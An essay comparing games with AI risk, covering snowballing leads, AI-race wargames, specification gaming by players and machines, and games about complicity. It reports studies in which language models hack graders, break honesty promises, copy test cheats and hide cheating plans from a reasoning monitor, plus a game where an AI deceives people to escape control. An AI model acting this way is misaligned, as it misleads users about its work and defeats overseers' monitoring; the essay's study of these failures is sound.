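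Players call this snowballing, and the familiar example is Monopoly, where money buys property and property brings in rent. Adams (2002) argues in *Designer's Notebook* that a game needs some positive feedback to end. The children's card game War has none and can go on for hours. Monopoly has the opposite fault, and the losing players usually spend another half an hour or more going bankrupt after everyone can see who will win.

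In the *Civilization* series, each player leads a people from its first settlement to the space age. Cities produce settlers, who found more cities. A larger empire can usually do more research and raise bigger armies, which it can use to take its neighbours' cities. SUNY Oswego's *Feedback Loops and Balance*, a set of lecture slides, uses this genre as its example of positive feedback and notes that such loops make the early game matter most. A player who founds a third city ten turns before anyone else may win because of that early lead.

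Designers can weaken a feedback loop without removing it. Adams compares chess, in which a captured piece leaves the board, with the Japanese game shogi, in which the captor can put it back as one of their own. Capturing is worth more in shogi, so a lead grows faster. Most strategy games don't let players seize and use an enemy's factories, because that would also make a lead grow faster. A machine that could take over its rivals' computers would be closer to the shogi case, since each capture would add to its own resources.

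### The arithmetic of a lead

A positive feedback loop alone does not let the leader pull away, because the other side may have one too. If two sides start at 110 and 100 and both grow by 10% a turn, the leader stays 1.1 times as big as the follower, even though the gap between them grows from 10 to about 108 after twenty-five turns and may look like a runaway lead.

The result changes if a bigger side also grows at a faster percentage rate. One such rule is

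dx/dt = 0.001x²

where x is a side's size and dx/dt is its growth per turn. A side of 100 starts out growing at 10% a turn, as before, but a side of 1,000 grows at 100% a turn. A side that starts at x₀ has reached a size of x₀ / (1 − 0.001·x₀·t) by turn t.

| Turn | Leader at 10% a turn | Follower at 10% a turn | Leader under the squared rule | Follower under the squared rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
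| 0 | 110 | 100 | 110 | 100 |
| 5 | 177 | 161 | 244 | 200 |
| 8 | 236 | 214 | 917 | 500 |
| 9 | 259 | 236 | 11,000 | 1,000 |

The formula makes the leader infinitely large at about turn 9.1, when the follower has only 1,100. Nothing real becomes infinite, so some limit would have to stop the growth before then. But on turn 5 the leader is 22% ahead, and an observer might reasonably think the race is still open.

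In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom uses the term *decisive strategic advantage* for a lead large enough to give its holder control of the world. He thinks the first project to build a superintelligence might gain one, especially if the machine can improve its own design. The squared rule crudely models this self-improvement by making more capable machines better at becoming more capable.

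Under both rules, the follower passes through every size the leader has passed through, a little later, though the table makes this hard to see. The delay is always exactly one turn under the 10% rule and about nine-tenths of a turn under the squared rule, where the follower's own size becomes infinite on turn 10. The squared rule changes how much the leader could do during that delay.

A decisive advantage therefore needs more than fast growth. The leader must be able to stop the follower in the time available, and must choose to do so. The United States had the atomic bomb four years before the Soviet Union and did not use those years to prevent a Soviet one. The arithmetic also depends on the two sides not competing for the same chips or electricity, and on the follower being unable to copy the leader. If the follower stole the leader's work on turn 9, it would jump from 1,000 to 11,000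 and the lead would disappear.

### Catch-up rules

Most designers don't want the leader to get too far ahead, because once the result is certain, the players' actions no longer matter. Racing games have many rules to prevent this. In *Wipeout*, a science fiction racing game, the vehicle in second place speeds up if the human player is in front, and the last few vehicles slow down if the player is at the back. *Super Monkey Ball* tends to give the player in last place a burst of speed, and the player in first place a bomb that fires forwards, where there is nobody to hit. Machinations' *Game systems* cites the best-known example, the blue shell in *Mario Kart*, which targets whoever is leading.

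Somebody who grows up on *Mario Kart* sees many leads disappear. They might come to expect that runaway leads generally correct themselves, and so worry too little about a company pulling ahead in AI. This is a guess, and there are reasons to doubt it. Players complain about the blue shell, an item that hits whoever is in first place, which suggests they regard it as a rule of that game rather than a fact about races. People who play *Civilization* learn the opposite lesson, that leads tend to grow, although its designers also intervene. In the last expansion to *Civilization V*, each extra city increases the amount of science needed to research a technology.

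Leads do shrink outside games, but only when someone acts to shrink them. Adams's example is American professional football, where the worst teams get first choice of the new players leaving college and no team may spend more than a fixed amount on salaries. The league wrote these rules and the teams accept them. AI companies don't belong to a league with rules like these. A company that falls behind can hire a rival's staff or copy its published work, and a government that falls behind can also steal or attack.

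### *Balance of Power*

Rivals can also escalate a conflict that neither wants. *The Theatre Europe Edition* (Why is this interesting?) describes mid-1980s films and books about nuclear war as either following ordinary people through the aftermath or showing governments failing to stop the escalation. *WarGames* was unusual in having a protagonist. Chris Crawford's game *Balance of Power* (1985) puts the player in charge of one of the governments.

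In *Balance of Power* (1985), the player is the American president or the Soviet general secretary for eight one-year turns, and the computer or a second person plays the other. Each side tries to gain prestige by helping friendly governments and undermining hostile ones. According to Crawford's manual, when one side objects to something the other has done, both must choose, in turn, between escalating and backing down. Backing down loses prestige. Escalating moves the world through numbered levels of military alert, called DefCons, with lower numbers being more dangerous. Beyond DefCon 4, a nuclear war, which both sides lose, may start by accident, and at DefCon 1 it is certain.

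In *Chris Crawford on Game Design* (2003), Crawford describes himself as a pacifist who was tired of profiting from war games and wanted to make an "unwar game". He found games about cooperation boring, so he kept the conflict and made war the way to lose. He also meant to show that quarrels between small countries could drag the superpowers into a nuclear war. In testing, however, the small countries produced so much petty activity that the game was no fun, so he reduced them to pawns. As a result, the published rules make the two superpowers alone responsible for nuclear war, and players could not have known that Crawford had once given a different explanation.

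Crawford narrates one of his own games in *A Sample Expert-Level Game*, on his website Erasmatazz. As president, he finds the Soviet Union arming rebels in the Philippines, an American ally, and demands that it stop. He expects the Soviets to give way, but they go to DefCon 4. After some thought he goes to DefCon 3, accepting a small risk of accidental war, and the Soviets back down, which gains him 17 points.

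In *Balance of Power*, winning a crisis makes the computer less willing to stand firm in the next one, so the player's advantage snowballs much as money does in Monopoly. Crawford uses his success to win easier points elsewhere. He goes to DefCon 3 again over Thailand, and a third time over Soviet aid to Nicaragua, but immediately admits that the Nicaraguan dispute was not worth the danger. A year later the Soviet Union invades Iran with 100,000 troops, and he suspects that his belligerence encouraged the invasion.

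So within one turn, a pacifist had risked nuclear war three times for a score, in a game he made to prevent war. If each visit to DefCon 3 carried a 2% chance of an accident, three visits would carry a risk of about 6%, and three in each of the eight years would raise it to 38%. A war can start in such a game even if nobody wants one and no single choice looks reckless.

A film such as *The Day After* (1983) can frighten its audience by showing a city burn. In a game, the same images could become a reward, and players might start wars to see them. When a war begins in *Balance of Power*, Crawford shows only a dark screen with a few lines of text, saying that there is no animated mushroom cloud and that "We do not reward failure."

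### Racing to build the machine

In January 2018, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge released a modification of *Civilization V* that adds superintelligent AI. Quarter to Three's *This Civilization V mod is a product of the University of Cambridge* explains that the modification replaces the standard science victory, building a spaceship, with AI research. This research brings benefits at first and eventually a superintelligence that masters all of science, but it also raises the risk of a rogue machine that destroys humanity and ends the game. According to MIT Technology Review's *A game of Civilization may help people understand AI's existential threat*, only safety research reduces this risk.

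Under the rules, the risk rises and falls with spending. The rules give the rogue machine no goal that a player could discover, and its reasons for destroying humanity come entirely from the game's fiction. The rules do represent the temptation its makers face. Only one civilization can win, but a mistake kills everybody, and a player who spends more on safety has less to spend on winning.

Shahar Avin, who managed that project, also helped to create *Intelligence Rising*, a role-playing exercise about the same race. Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox (2020), in *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play*, describe an early version for eight people:

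- Two people play the leaders of each of four organizations, which are the American and Chinese governments and the companies Alphabet and Tencent.
- In each turn they negotiate, then choose actions, some of them secret.
- Each organization assigns its AI researchers to projects on a chart of technologies, where earlier discoveries unlock later ones. A team rolls one die for every unit of research talent that it commits.
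- A number called "world chaos" tracks global instability.
- A facilitator decides what happens when players try something that the rules don't cover.

Even in this version, players in almost all games kept putting every resource they could spare into more advanced technology, including after earlier advances had proved dangerous.

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 later games, played from September 2020 to July 2024. The games lead up to *radically transformative AI*, meaning AI that would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. A team that builds it has to roll dice to find out whether it is safe.

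The games seldom produced a single runaway winner. Several teams often reached the final technology together on the last turn, partly because theft of AI models and research secrets was among the most common events. In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked to stop the leader from finishing. Theft and attacks also worked as catch-up rules, though nobody added them to keep the race exciting. The games left Gruetzemacher and colleagues more worried about war. They point out that a government might attack because it believes its rival is about to gain a decisive advantage, even if that belief is wrong.

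Agreements to slow down were rare, and usually at least one party secretly broke them. Games went better when players paused before reaching the most advanced systems. But no team that had such a system delayed using it because of safety worries, although the facilitator explicitly offered that choice in almost every game. Many of these players already knew about the risks of AI, so ignorance is a poor explanation for their choices.

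A simple calculation with invented numbers gives a better one. Suppose two teams finish their systems at the same time. A system launched now has a 20% chance of being unsafe. One more turn of safety work would cut that to 5%. A team scores 100 for winning alone, 50 for winning jointly and 0 for losing to its rival. If either system is unsafe, the result is a catastrophe for both teams. The table shows a team's average score.

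| Choice | If the rival waits | If the rival launches |
|---|---|---|
| Launch, when a catastrophe scores 0 | 80 | 32 |
| Wait, when a catastrophe scores 0 | 45 | 0 |
| Launch, when a catastrophe scores −1,000 | −120 | −328 |
| Wait, when a catastrophe scores −1,000 | −52 | −200 |

Whatever its rival does, each team does better by launching if a catastrophe is no worse than losing, and by waiting if a catastrophe is far worse. In the first case, if both teams launch, they average 32 each, but they would get 45 each if both waited.

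Designers find it hard to make any outcome of a game worse for the player than losing. In *Balance of Power*, a player who destroys civilization and a player who finishes with slightly less prestige than the rival have both lost, and either can start again. A player who is behind on the last turn therefore has little reason not to gamble, even if the gamble could destroy the world. This may explain some of the attacks and hasty launches in *Intelligence Rising*. Real leaders could lose their own lives and families, which should make them more careful, but governments still took nuclear risks in the Cold War.

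A player can break a treaty on the last turn without facing retaliation, because the others have no later turn in which to respond. Deadlines can also affect how machines play. In 2026, researchers had language models lead rival states through simulated nuclear crises, and one model turned to nuclear weapons when it faced defeat by a deadline. A real AI race would probably not have a final turn that everyone knew about in advance.

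### What the facilitators could see

The evidence from *Intelligence Rising* consists of what was remembered by three people who helped design the game, ran it, decided the results of many actions and then wrote the paper. They filled in a record form for only 17 of the 43 games. They also compared notes regularly, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between three independent observers would be. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge all of this. Most of the players were unusually interested in AI, and came largely from Britain and other rich countries.

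A few of the findings were partly built into the rules. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that governments reacted too slowly to new technology in most games. But they had designed the game so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early, and had deliberately made progress faster than they expected it to be in reality. Real progress up to 2024 was closer to the game's pace than to their forecasts. The governments' slowness is better evidence of what people do under those rules than of what real governments will do. Teams' refusal to delay a launch is somewhat stronger evidence, because the rules allowed a delay and the facilitators suggested it.

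Players often objected to the idea that one company could become rich enough to control the future. Gruetzemacher and colleagues can't tell whether this showed a sound grasp of markets or a failure of imagination, and they mention the East India Company as a precedent for such a company. People who had learned from other games that a leader's advantage shrinks on its own would presumably raise the same objection, but nobody asked the players what other games they had played.

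Nobody plays the machine in either the *Civilization* modification or *Intelligence Rising*. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, runs exercises in which one participant plays the AI systems and others play governments and companies. The participant playing the AI can hide its goals from the other players and wait for a good moment to act on them, which a roll of the dice can't represent. But that participant's idea of what a machine would want may well come from a film. About 25 of these exercises informed the group's *AI 2027* (2025), a written scenario of a race between American and Chinese developers. Its readers can follow the reasoning behind each step, much as readers of Branwen's story can, without having to negotiate or roll dice.

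## Players who exploit the rules and machines that do the same

When players of *Intelligence Rising* try something that the rules don't cover, a facilitator decides what happens. Most video games have no facilitator. A move that the designers never thought of works if the software allows it, and some players look for such moves. Machines that learn by trial and error find them too, sometimes in the same games. Looking for these moves is the closest that players come to specification gaming, in which a machine meets the wording of an objective but defeats its purpose.

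### Min-maxing

To *min-max* is to put everything into what the rules reward and nothing into the rest. The term comes from role-playing games, where a player might raise a warrior's strength to the maximum and leave the character with no charm or learning. An essay at Game Developer, a website for people who make games, gives the example of the first *Final Fantasy*, where players choose a party of four characters and picking four fighters makes a very strong and very boring party. Players often use "min-maxing" as an insult.

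Soren Johnson, co-designer of *Civilization III* and lead designer of *Civilization IV*, describes a larger case in his 2011 *Game Developer* column "Water Finds a Crack". Each city works the square it stands on for free, plus one square for every citizen. A hundred citizens therefore work 105 squares in five large cities, but 150 in fifty tiny ones. Players who noticed this covered the map with tiny cities, a strategy they called "infinite city sleaze". It made the hardest difficulty level easy to beat, but managing a hundred cities was a nightmare. Johnson writes that "given the opportunity, players will optimize the fun out of a game", and says that these players often couldn't stop even though they knew they were breaking the game.

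In the role-playing game *Morrowind*, running makes a character more athletic, so some players spent hours running into a wall. In Nguyen's terms, the game's goal had displaced their purpose in playing it.

### Exploits and patches

Players also look for loopholes. In *Twere Well It Were Done Quickly*, Ricksand borrows a distinction between glitches and exploits from the YouTuber EZScape. A *glitch* is a mechanic the designers didn't intend, such as a way to pass through a solid wall. An *exploit* uses a mechanic that works as intended to get a result nobody intended.

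Johnson's example of an exploit is "lumberjacking" in *Civilization III*. Cutting down a forest gives the nearest city ten units of production, and a later technology lets workers plant new forests. Each rule is reasonable, but together they give endless production to anyone willing to keep planting and felling trees on every square of their empire. The *Civilization* team had a saying for how players find such exploits, "water finds a crack". Players can't forget an exploit once they know about it, and designers seldom find exploits first, because thousands of players try things after release and compare notes online.

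The designer Raph Koster had described the same habit in a 2003 conference talk, *Theory of Fun*. Clever players who see a quicker path take it instead of the "intended gameplay", then make the game as predictable as they can, which makes it dull.

Designers respond by changing the rules. In *Civilization IV*, Johnson's team charged players for the upkeep of each city, and the charge rose with the total number of cities. He writes that this finally ended infinite city sleaze. *Civilization V* (2010) replaced the charge with another limit on expansion, but players were soon filling the map with small cities again. The game's last expansion pack added a research penalty for extra cities in another attempt to stop them.

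Players may also resent a patch. People who lost a battle in a *Civilization* game could reload a saved game and fight it again until they won. In *Civilization III*, the designers stored the random numbers with the saved game, so a replayed battle always ended the same way. Some players were grateful that they no longer felt tempted to reload. Many others missed being able to change the result, and a few thought the game was cheating them. The team made the new rule optional.

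### Speedrunning

Speedrunners try to finish games as fast as possible, and most of their communities allow glitches. In *The Legend of Zelda: The Wind Waker* (2002), the hero, Link, sails between islands, and a crossing can take five minutes. *The Speedrunning museum of accidents* (Scully-Blaker, 2018) explains how runners found that Link could build up enormous speed while treading water and then cross the sea in seconds. Nintendo removed this "super swimming" from its 2013 remake, so runners of the new version had to plan another route. The small studio behind *A Hat in Time* (2017) was more accommodating, promising not to fix an exploit after release if speedrunners valued it and ordinary players were unlikely to run into it.

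Runners write their own rules and divide each game into categories. In *Super Mario Bros.*, the *any%* category requires only that the player reach the ending. The American runner Niftski set the record of 4 minutes 54.299 seconds on 31 October 2026, playing just eight of the 32 levels. The *glitchless* record is about eight seconds slower. It still skips most of the game, because the category allows "warp zones", shortcuts that the designers hid in the game. A third category bans warp zones but allows glitches, and its record is nearly nineteen minutes. According to Speed Demos Archive's *What is a speedrun?*, communities add categories like these partly because the unrestricted version of a game can be uninteresting.

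It is often hard to say what counts as a glitch. Runners of another Zelda game, *Ocarina of Time*, walk backwards because it is faster. They also kill Link on purpose, since the game revives him somewhere more convenient. The designers meant players to revive there, but presumably did not intend them to use death as a way to travel. The community settles such cases by voting and publishes a list of what it allows. Ricksand points out that the same run could therefore set a record or be invalid depending on its date. According to 0xabad1dea (2018), runners of *Pokémon Red* and *Blue* changed their minds several times about whether one time-saving trick was a glitch.

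These votes can lead to bitter disputes. Kotaku (2026) reports that the *Super Mario Bros.* moderators banned runners from swapping input devices during a run, four months after voting to allow it. Niftski accused a rival of rigging the vote, and the moderators reversed the ban that summer.

### What players count as cheating

Games researcher Mia Consalvo interviewed 24 players and surveyed another 50 for *Gaining Advantage* (2005), and they disagreed about what cheating was and when it was acceptable. *Rule Sets, Cheating, and Magic Circles* (Consalvo, 2005) reports that many players define cheating narrowly and then break rules freely because they are stuck, because part of the game bores them, or because playing God is fun. Most still felt a need to justify themselves. *There is No Magic Circle* (Consalvo, 2009) describes one player who uses cheat codes only after finishing a game without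 them, and another who cheated online only because everybody else did and they all knew it.

Keogh (2016), in *On Digital Cheating*, offers a reason for the confusion. Nothing physically prevents a footballer from picking up the ball and running with it, so football needs a rule against it. In the video game *FIFA 16*, as far as Keogh knows, players can't do it. People still have to decide which of the actions that software makes possible are acceptable. Hemmingsen (2020), in *Code is Law*, compares a game's code to the laws of physics. On this view, a speedrunner who slips through a wall is like Dick Fosbury, who won at the high jump by going over the bar backwards. Fosbury used gravity in a way that other jumpers hadn't thought of, without breaking any rule.

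### The boat that never finished

The best-known case of a machine exploiting a game's rules comes from *CoastRunners*, a boat-racing game. In *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* (2016), Jack Clark and Dario Amodei of OpenAI described training a system to play it by trial and error. The game awards points for hitting targets along the course, but none directly for progress around it. The system found a lagoon where it could turn the boat in circles and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. The boat caught fire, rammed other boats, went the wrong way and never finished the race. On average, the system scored about 20% more than human players.

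Victoria Krakovna, who also wrote about the robot arm and the Lego block, keeps a public list of such cases, several of them from games. One program paused *Tetris* just before losing and left it paused. Another found a bug in *Q\*bert* that made the platforms flash and gave it nearly a million points. In EZScape's terms, the boat used an exploit and the *Q\*bert* program used a glitch, but the distinction didn't affect either system's training, which counted only points.

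Researchers patch their objectives much as designers patch their games. *Navigates Like Me* (Milani, Juliani and colleagues, 2023) describes agents that had learned to walk to a target in a team combat game. The agents gained reward for getting closer and for arriving, and lost a little for every step and more for dying. They reached the target reliably, but bumped into walls and swung the camera wildly. Milani and colleagues added a penalty for each of these habits and gave the agent finer steering. Human judges then could not reliably tell videos of the new agent from videos of a person. The old agents had ignored something that seemed too obvious to put in the score, rather than found a loophole.

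### Language models and their graders

The program steering the boat had no information about what a race is for. A language model has been trained on text about races, tests and cheating, so researchers can test whether it distinguishes the score from the purpose of the task, and which one it pursues.

A model that aims for high scores and a model that aims to help are hard to tell apart, because they behave identically whenever helping earns high scores. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separate the two by changing what a model believes. They train two copies of a model, each on about nine thousand invented documents, such as memos, news articles and style guides. One copy learns that the *grader*, the automatic program that scores its answers, prefers double quotation marks in computer code while users prefer single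 ones. The other learns the reverse. If each copy writes code in the style it has learned the grader prefers, the model is following the grader.

The documents have to describe two parties with opposing tastes. When Højmark and colleagues described only one party's taste in early trials, models acted as if everyone else shared it. They also tested the method on models they had trained to please a particular party, and on short programming tasks it identified the right party every time.

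They then applied it to snapshots of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run that included no safety training. In one test, the model has promised a supervisor that it will be honest, but it can finish its task only by breaking that promise. The documents said either that the grader rewards finishing and OpenAI's leaders prefer honesty, or that the grader rewards honesty and the leaders prefer finishing.

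| Snapshot of o3 | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Beliefs about the grader made a difference of 16 percentage points early in training and 78 points later. Højmark and colleagues also tested a model trained in how to cheat on tests, and it was more than twice as sensitive to the grader's preferences as the original. The results cover coding tasks, and the trend in o3 was stronger on some than on others. They don't show how the finished o3, with its safety training, would behave.

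In a second set of experiments, the models were given the rule and could also see what others had done. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming problems in which one of the tests was wrong, so correct code would fail it. The instructions forbade special tricks to pass the tests and told agents to report a problem they couldn't solve. An agent cheated if it wrote code to produce the wrong answer the faulty test expected. Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them copies of a single OpenAI model.

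When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of everyone's submissions, 33% cheated in the first round, before the record contained anything. Vaid traced most of this to one sentence telling agents that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests. Among agents that could see the system had accepted another agent's cheat, 94% cheated too.

An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheating submissions, yet 34% of the agents who then saw them still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, where no submission was labelled, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Warnings from honest agents slowed the spread of cheating, and no agents cheated when the networks moved on to a second problem.

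Not every model copied cheats. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid notes that another study found an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model, so the ranking may depend on the setting.

Vaid suggests that an accepted cheat may work as permission, or may simply supply a method that passes the test. A line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%, although the code was the same, which suggests that permission matters. Many agents also copied cheats that nobody had approved, which suggests that the method matters too. Players get both methods and permission from each other. A forum post explains how to plant and fell the forests, and the player who cheated because everyone else did took their cheating as permission.

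### The comparison, step by step

| | *Civilization III* player | *CoastRunners* boat | Vaid's coding agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | Production, which helps to win the game | Points for hitting targets | Passing the visible tests |
| Purpose | An enjoyable game | Finishing the race | Code that solves the problem |
| Search | Thousands of people try things and compare notes | Training repeats the game and strengthens whatever raised the score | Agents read the tests and each other's code |
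| Discovery | Planting and felling the same forests | Circling in the lagoon | Code that returns the faulty test's wrong answer |

The three differ most in how they find exploits. A *Civilization* player reads two rules, sees what they do together and knows at once that the designers missed it. In training, the boat's system tried many actions, and those that earned points became more frequent until the boat was going in circles. Nothing in that process corresponds to the player's realization. Language models can work out a trick in words, as a person would, or copy one.

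Boredom also limits how far human players exploit the rules. Felling forests is tedious, and most people eventually want to do something else. The program steering the boat had nothing else to do, so repetition did not make circling the lagoon any less worthwhile.

Patches can fail in similar ways. Vaid describes a 2025 experiment in which Bowen Baker and colleagues had a second model read a coding model's reasoning, and penalized the coding model for plans to cheat. Under strong training pressure, the coding model kept cheating but stopped writing down its plans. A *Civilization* designer can discover new exploits more easily, because players who find them usually boast about them.

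### Where the likeness fails

Speedrunners know how the designers intended the game to be played. Hemmingsen argues that the chief value of speedrunning is in subverting those intentions, which runners couldn't do without knowing them. Runners are also open about their methods. Anyone who watches an any% run knows that glitches are allowed, and a runner who wants to avoid them can enter another category. An agent that cheats on a faulty test hands over code that looks finished, and its user may believe the code works. The speedrunning equivalent would be submitting a run that uses glitches to the glitchless category, which runners regard as cheating.

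An exploit in a single-player game harms nobody, but in an online game it can affect other players. Consalvo discusses a program called WoW Glider, which played *World of Warcraft* on its owner's behalf, killing monsters along a set route. It could use up things other players needed or upset the prices in the game's markets. Some players might respond by killing the characters it controlled, and the game's publisher sued its makers. The players' losses were mostly in the game, whereas if a company relies on code that passes its tests by a trick, the failure happens in the company's own systems.

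The boat had no separate idea of the game's purpose. It never had a race in mind, so calling it a cheat makes little sense. People often say the same of trained machines in general, but this is less safe to say about language models. The late snapshots of o3 had learned both what OpenAI's leaders wanted and what the grader rewarded, and they often acted on the second. Vaid's agents had the rule in their instructions. In that respect they are more like speedrunners than the boat was. But a player who optimizes the fun out of a game still wants fun and can notice that it has gone, whereas a model may represent its developers' wishes accurately without wanting them fulfilled.

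### Concept or analogy?

A player who fells the same forest for the tenth time is engaged in specification gaming, with a human as the optimizer. The player meets the objective set by the rules, but the purpose of the game is lost. Players who follow a game through several patches can also learn that capable designers leave gaps and that closing one gap sends people looking for the next. Both lessons apply to machines. A story can teach the first just as well, since the paused *Tetris* game makes the point in a sentence. The second takes longer to tell, and most films about a badly worded instruction, such as *M3GAN*, end before anyone has tried to write a better one.

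Play offers only an analogy for the machine's motives, and the analogy can mislead. A speedrunner enjoys outwitting the programmers and might imagine that the boat enjoys it too. Players also tend to admire a good exploit. Koster says they are "very good at seeing past fiction", so they see a power-up where critics see a crime. This skill should help players notice what a score leaves out, but it could equally make the omission seem unimportant.

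Researchers could test whether gamers grasp the idea better than other people. They could show both groups the original reward from the walking experiment, which gave points for getting closer and arriving and penalties for delay and death, and ask how the agent will move. Anyone who predicts that it will scrape along the walls has understood something general about scores. The test may be hard even for experts. Johnson admits that designers often don't understand their own games until they see other people play them. Milani and colleagues, who included staff of a game studio, identified the collisions by watching the agents after training.

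## When the player causes the catastrophe

Some designers try to shock players, which is hard when players see what critics consider a crime as just a power-up. These designers want players to feel *complicity*, a sense of sharing responsibility for harm that happened through their own play. A film can make its audience pity a victim, but the audience didn't hurt anybody. A game designer can hide what the player's goal means until the player reaches it, provide only a harmful tool, or let the player choose harm for the sake of power or completeness.

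### Hiding the destination in *Train*

Brenda Romero, an American designer then called Brenda Brathwaite, made the board game *Train* in 2009. In *The Mechanic is the Message*, Romero writes that the series it belongs to makes the participant part of the experience "rather than a passive observer". Only one copy of the game exists. Three model railway tracks run across a broken window, and three players use grey boxcars to carry yellow wooden pawns to the end of the line. Logas (2011) explains in *Meta-Rules and Complicity in Brenda Brathwaite's Train* that on each turn a player can roll a die to load pawns or move a car, draw a card, or play one. Some cards derail a car or switch it to another track. A player whose car arrives turns over a card naming the destination, a Nazi camp.

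In *Brenda Brathwaite*, Crair (2010) describes three students playing at a museum in California. Rob arrived first, turned over "Dachau" and put ten pawns on the card. On his next turn he brought a second boxcar to the end of the line and drew "Chelmno". Romero, who was watching, was dismayed and asked the players whether they knew the rules let them save the pawns. Jon, who had known the subject all along, soon quit. Rob followed, and Helen said, "I win."

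Romero left gaps in the rules so that players would have to discuss them. When a car derails, for example, half the passengers "refuse to reboard", and the players must decide what happens to them. Earlier players used such gaps to stop the trains, and one declared that the Allies had landed. The last rule is that the game is over when it ends, so players can stop whenever they like.

Logas argues that the complicity therefore comes from unwritten conventions, such as trying to win, finishing what one starts and not spoiling the game for others, rather than from the written rules. Players who guess the subject early often try to sabotage the trains without telling anyone why. Spectators follow conventions too. At a session Logas attended, onlookers whispered in horror but didn't step in until a player had delivered his first load and started on another.

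Critics call *Train* a trick. A commenter on Short's *Train* (2009), a blog post about the game, objected that until the first card turns over, the pawns could be people escaping a nuclear strike. Stewart Woods, a board-game scholar whom Crair quotes, asks whether someone who has just won at chess should feel guilty on hearing that the white pieces were all gay. Romero answers that the broken glass and the boxcars hardly conceal the subject. Even so, it is hard to blame players for taking the pawns to a destination they didn't know. The objection doesn't apply to Rob's second boxcar, because by then he had read the first card.

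Kaufman makes a different criticism in *To the (fictional) concentration camp*, arguing that *Train* refers to Jewish history but contains no Jewish people whom players could see as human, and that game scholars usually discuss it from a non-Jewish point of view. Finding oneself cast as a perpetrator is presumably a different experience for someone whose relatives were on the trains.

### One weapon in *September 12th*

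In Gonzalo Frasca's *September 12th* (2003), the player looks down on a Middle Eastern town where a few terrorists walk among the civilians, and can only fire missiles. Ehrentraut explains in *Meaningful Play* that people keep moving while a missile is on its way, so it usually kills bystanders. Others mourn them and become terrorists. In a press release that appears in The NEXT's *September 12th, A Toy World*, Frasca says that the screen is full of terrorists after a couple of minutes of play.

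Every shot does harm, but the player can choose not to fire. PopMatters' *September 12th, A Toy World* reports that when the reviewer left the simulation alone for an hour, things got neither better nor worse. The Vault Publication's *Art and Terror* (2021) argues that failing to act is deadly too, but the danger it describes comes from the real attacks of 2001, and Frasca's rules include no such attack. The game also has no aid or diplomacy, and the PopMatters reviewer complained that players learn only that missiles are bad.

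Frasca tells players they can't win or lose, so the reviewer invented goals. The first was to destroy every building, the next to kill everybody, and the last to turn the whole population into terrorists, which was the only one that proved possible.

The game would resemble specification gaming if it awarded a point for each dead terrorist. Because mourners become terrorists, an optimizer would bomb civilians on purpose to create more terrorists to kill, even though whoever chose the score wanted less terrorism.

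### Killing for completeness in *Undertale*

In Toby Fox's role-playing game *Undertale* (2015), a child falls into an underground world of monsters. The player can finish the game without killing any of them, or can try to kill them all, which players call the genocide route. On that route, the player has to walk back and forth in each area, killing every monster that appears, until none are left and the screen reads "But nobody came." Most fights end with one blow, so much of the route is dull.

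These players know what they are doing and have an alternative. Some want the power that comes from killing. Others have already finished the game peacefully and like the characters, but kill them anyway to see everything Fox made. Sans, a skeleton who fights the player near the end, says that the player does this because they can, and therefore feels they have to. This motive is closer to that of Bostrom's paperclip maximizer than hatred would be, since the player kills the characters only to see the rest of the game's content.

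Fox also accuses people who aren't playing. Another character, Flowey, sneers at those who want to see the killings but are too weak to carry them out, and guesses that one of them is watching now. Many people watch the route on video. If the taunt makes them uncomfortable, then the player isn't the only one who is complicit.

### Playing the escaped machine

In *Endgame: Singularity*, a free strategy game from the 2000s, the player is a newly self-aware AI hiding from humanity. The player earns money online, acquires computers around the world and uses them for research. The game tracks the suspicion of the public, the press, scientists and secret services, and a group's suspicion rises when it discovers one of the player's bases. If any group becomes certain that the AI exists, people destroy it. The player wins by researching a technology that puts the AI beyond human reach.

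In *Endgame: Singularity*, being discovered ends the game, so players have a reason to deceive people whatever they plan to do later. Survival, like the resources in *Universal Paperclips*, is useful for almost any goal. But *Endgame: Singularity* does little to make players feel complicit. It shows no victims, and players may come to see themselves as the ones being hunted.

In *Heart of the Machine*, which Arcen Games released in early access in January 2025, the player is a newly self-aware AI in a crowded future city and can protect, exploit or kill its inhabitants. This choice makes players more responsible for what happens, but it also means that the player supplies the machine's values. In *Universal Paperclips*, by contrast, the player has to release the HypnoDrones to progress.

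### Why players feel responsible

Researchers have studied complicity most closely in *Spec Ops: The Line* (2012), a military shooting game about an American officer, Captain Walker, in a Dubai ruined by sandstorms. About halfway through, the player fires white phosphorus at what seem to be enemy soldiers. The player then has to walk slowly among the burning men and finds that the attack also killed the civilians the soldiers were guarding.

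In *The Positive Discomfort of Spec Ops*, Jørgensen identifies three techniques behind the scene's effect. The designers first make players believe they are playing an ordinary shooting game. They then dwell on the results of the attack and time the discovery so that the player's mood collapses. Ted, a 25-year-old player, said shooting from above had been fun, but what he found afterwards knocked him "completely down to the ground".

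Miguel Sicart, whose work Jørgensen draws on, argues that complicity leads players to reason morally instead of treating each move as a purely tactical problem. In *Playing with Trauma*, Smethurst and Craps (2015) study *The Walking Dead*, a game about survivors of a zombie outbreak. According to Jørgensen, they attribute players' sense of responsibility to direct control over events and a wish to keep the main character alive. Many of the game's choices lead to mostly the same outcome, so players can feel responsible for events they had little power to change.

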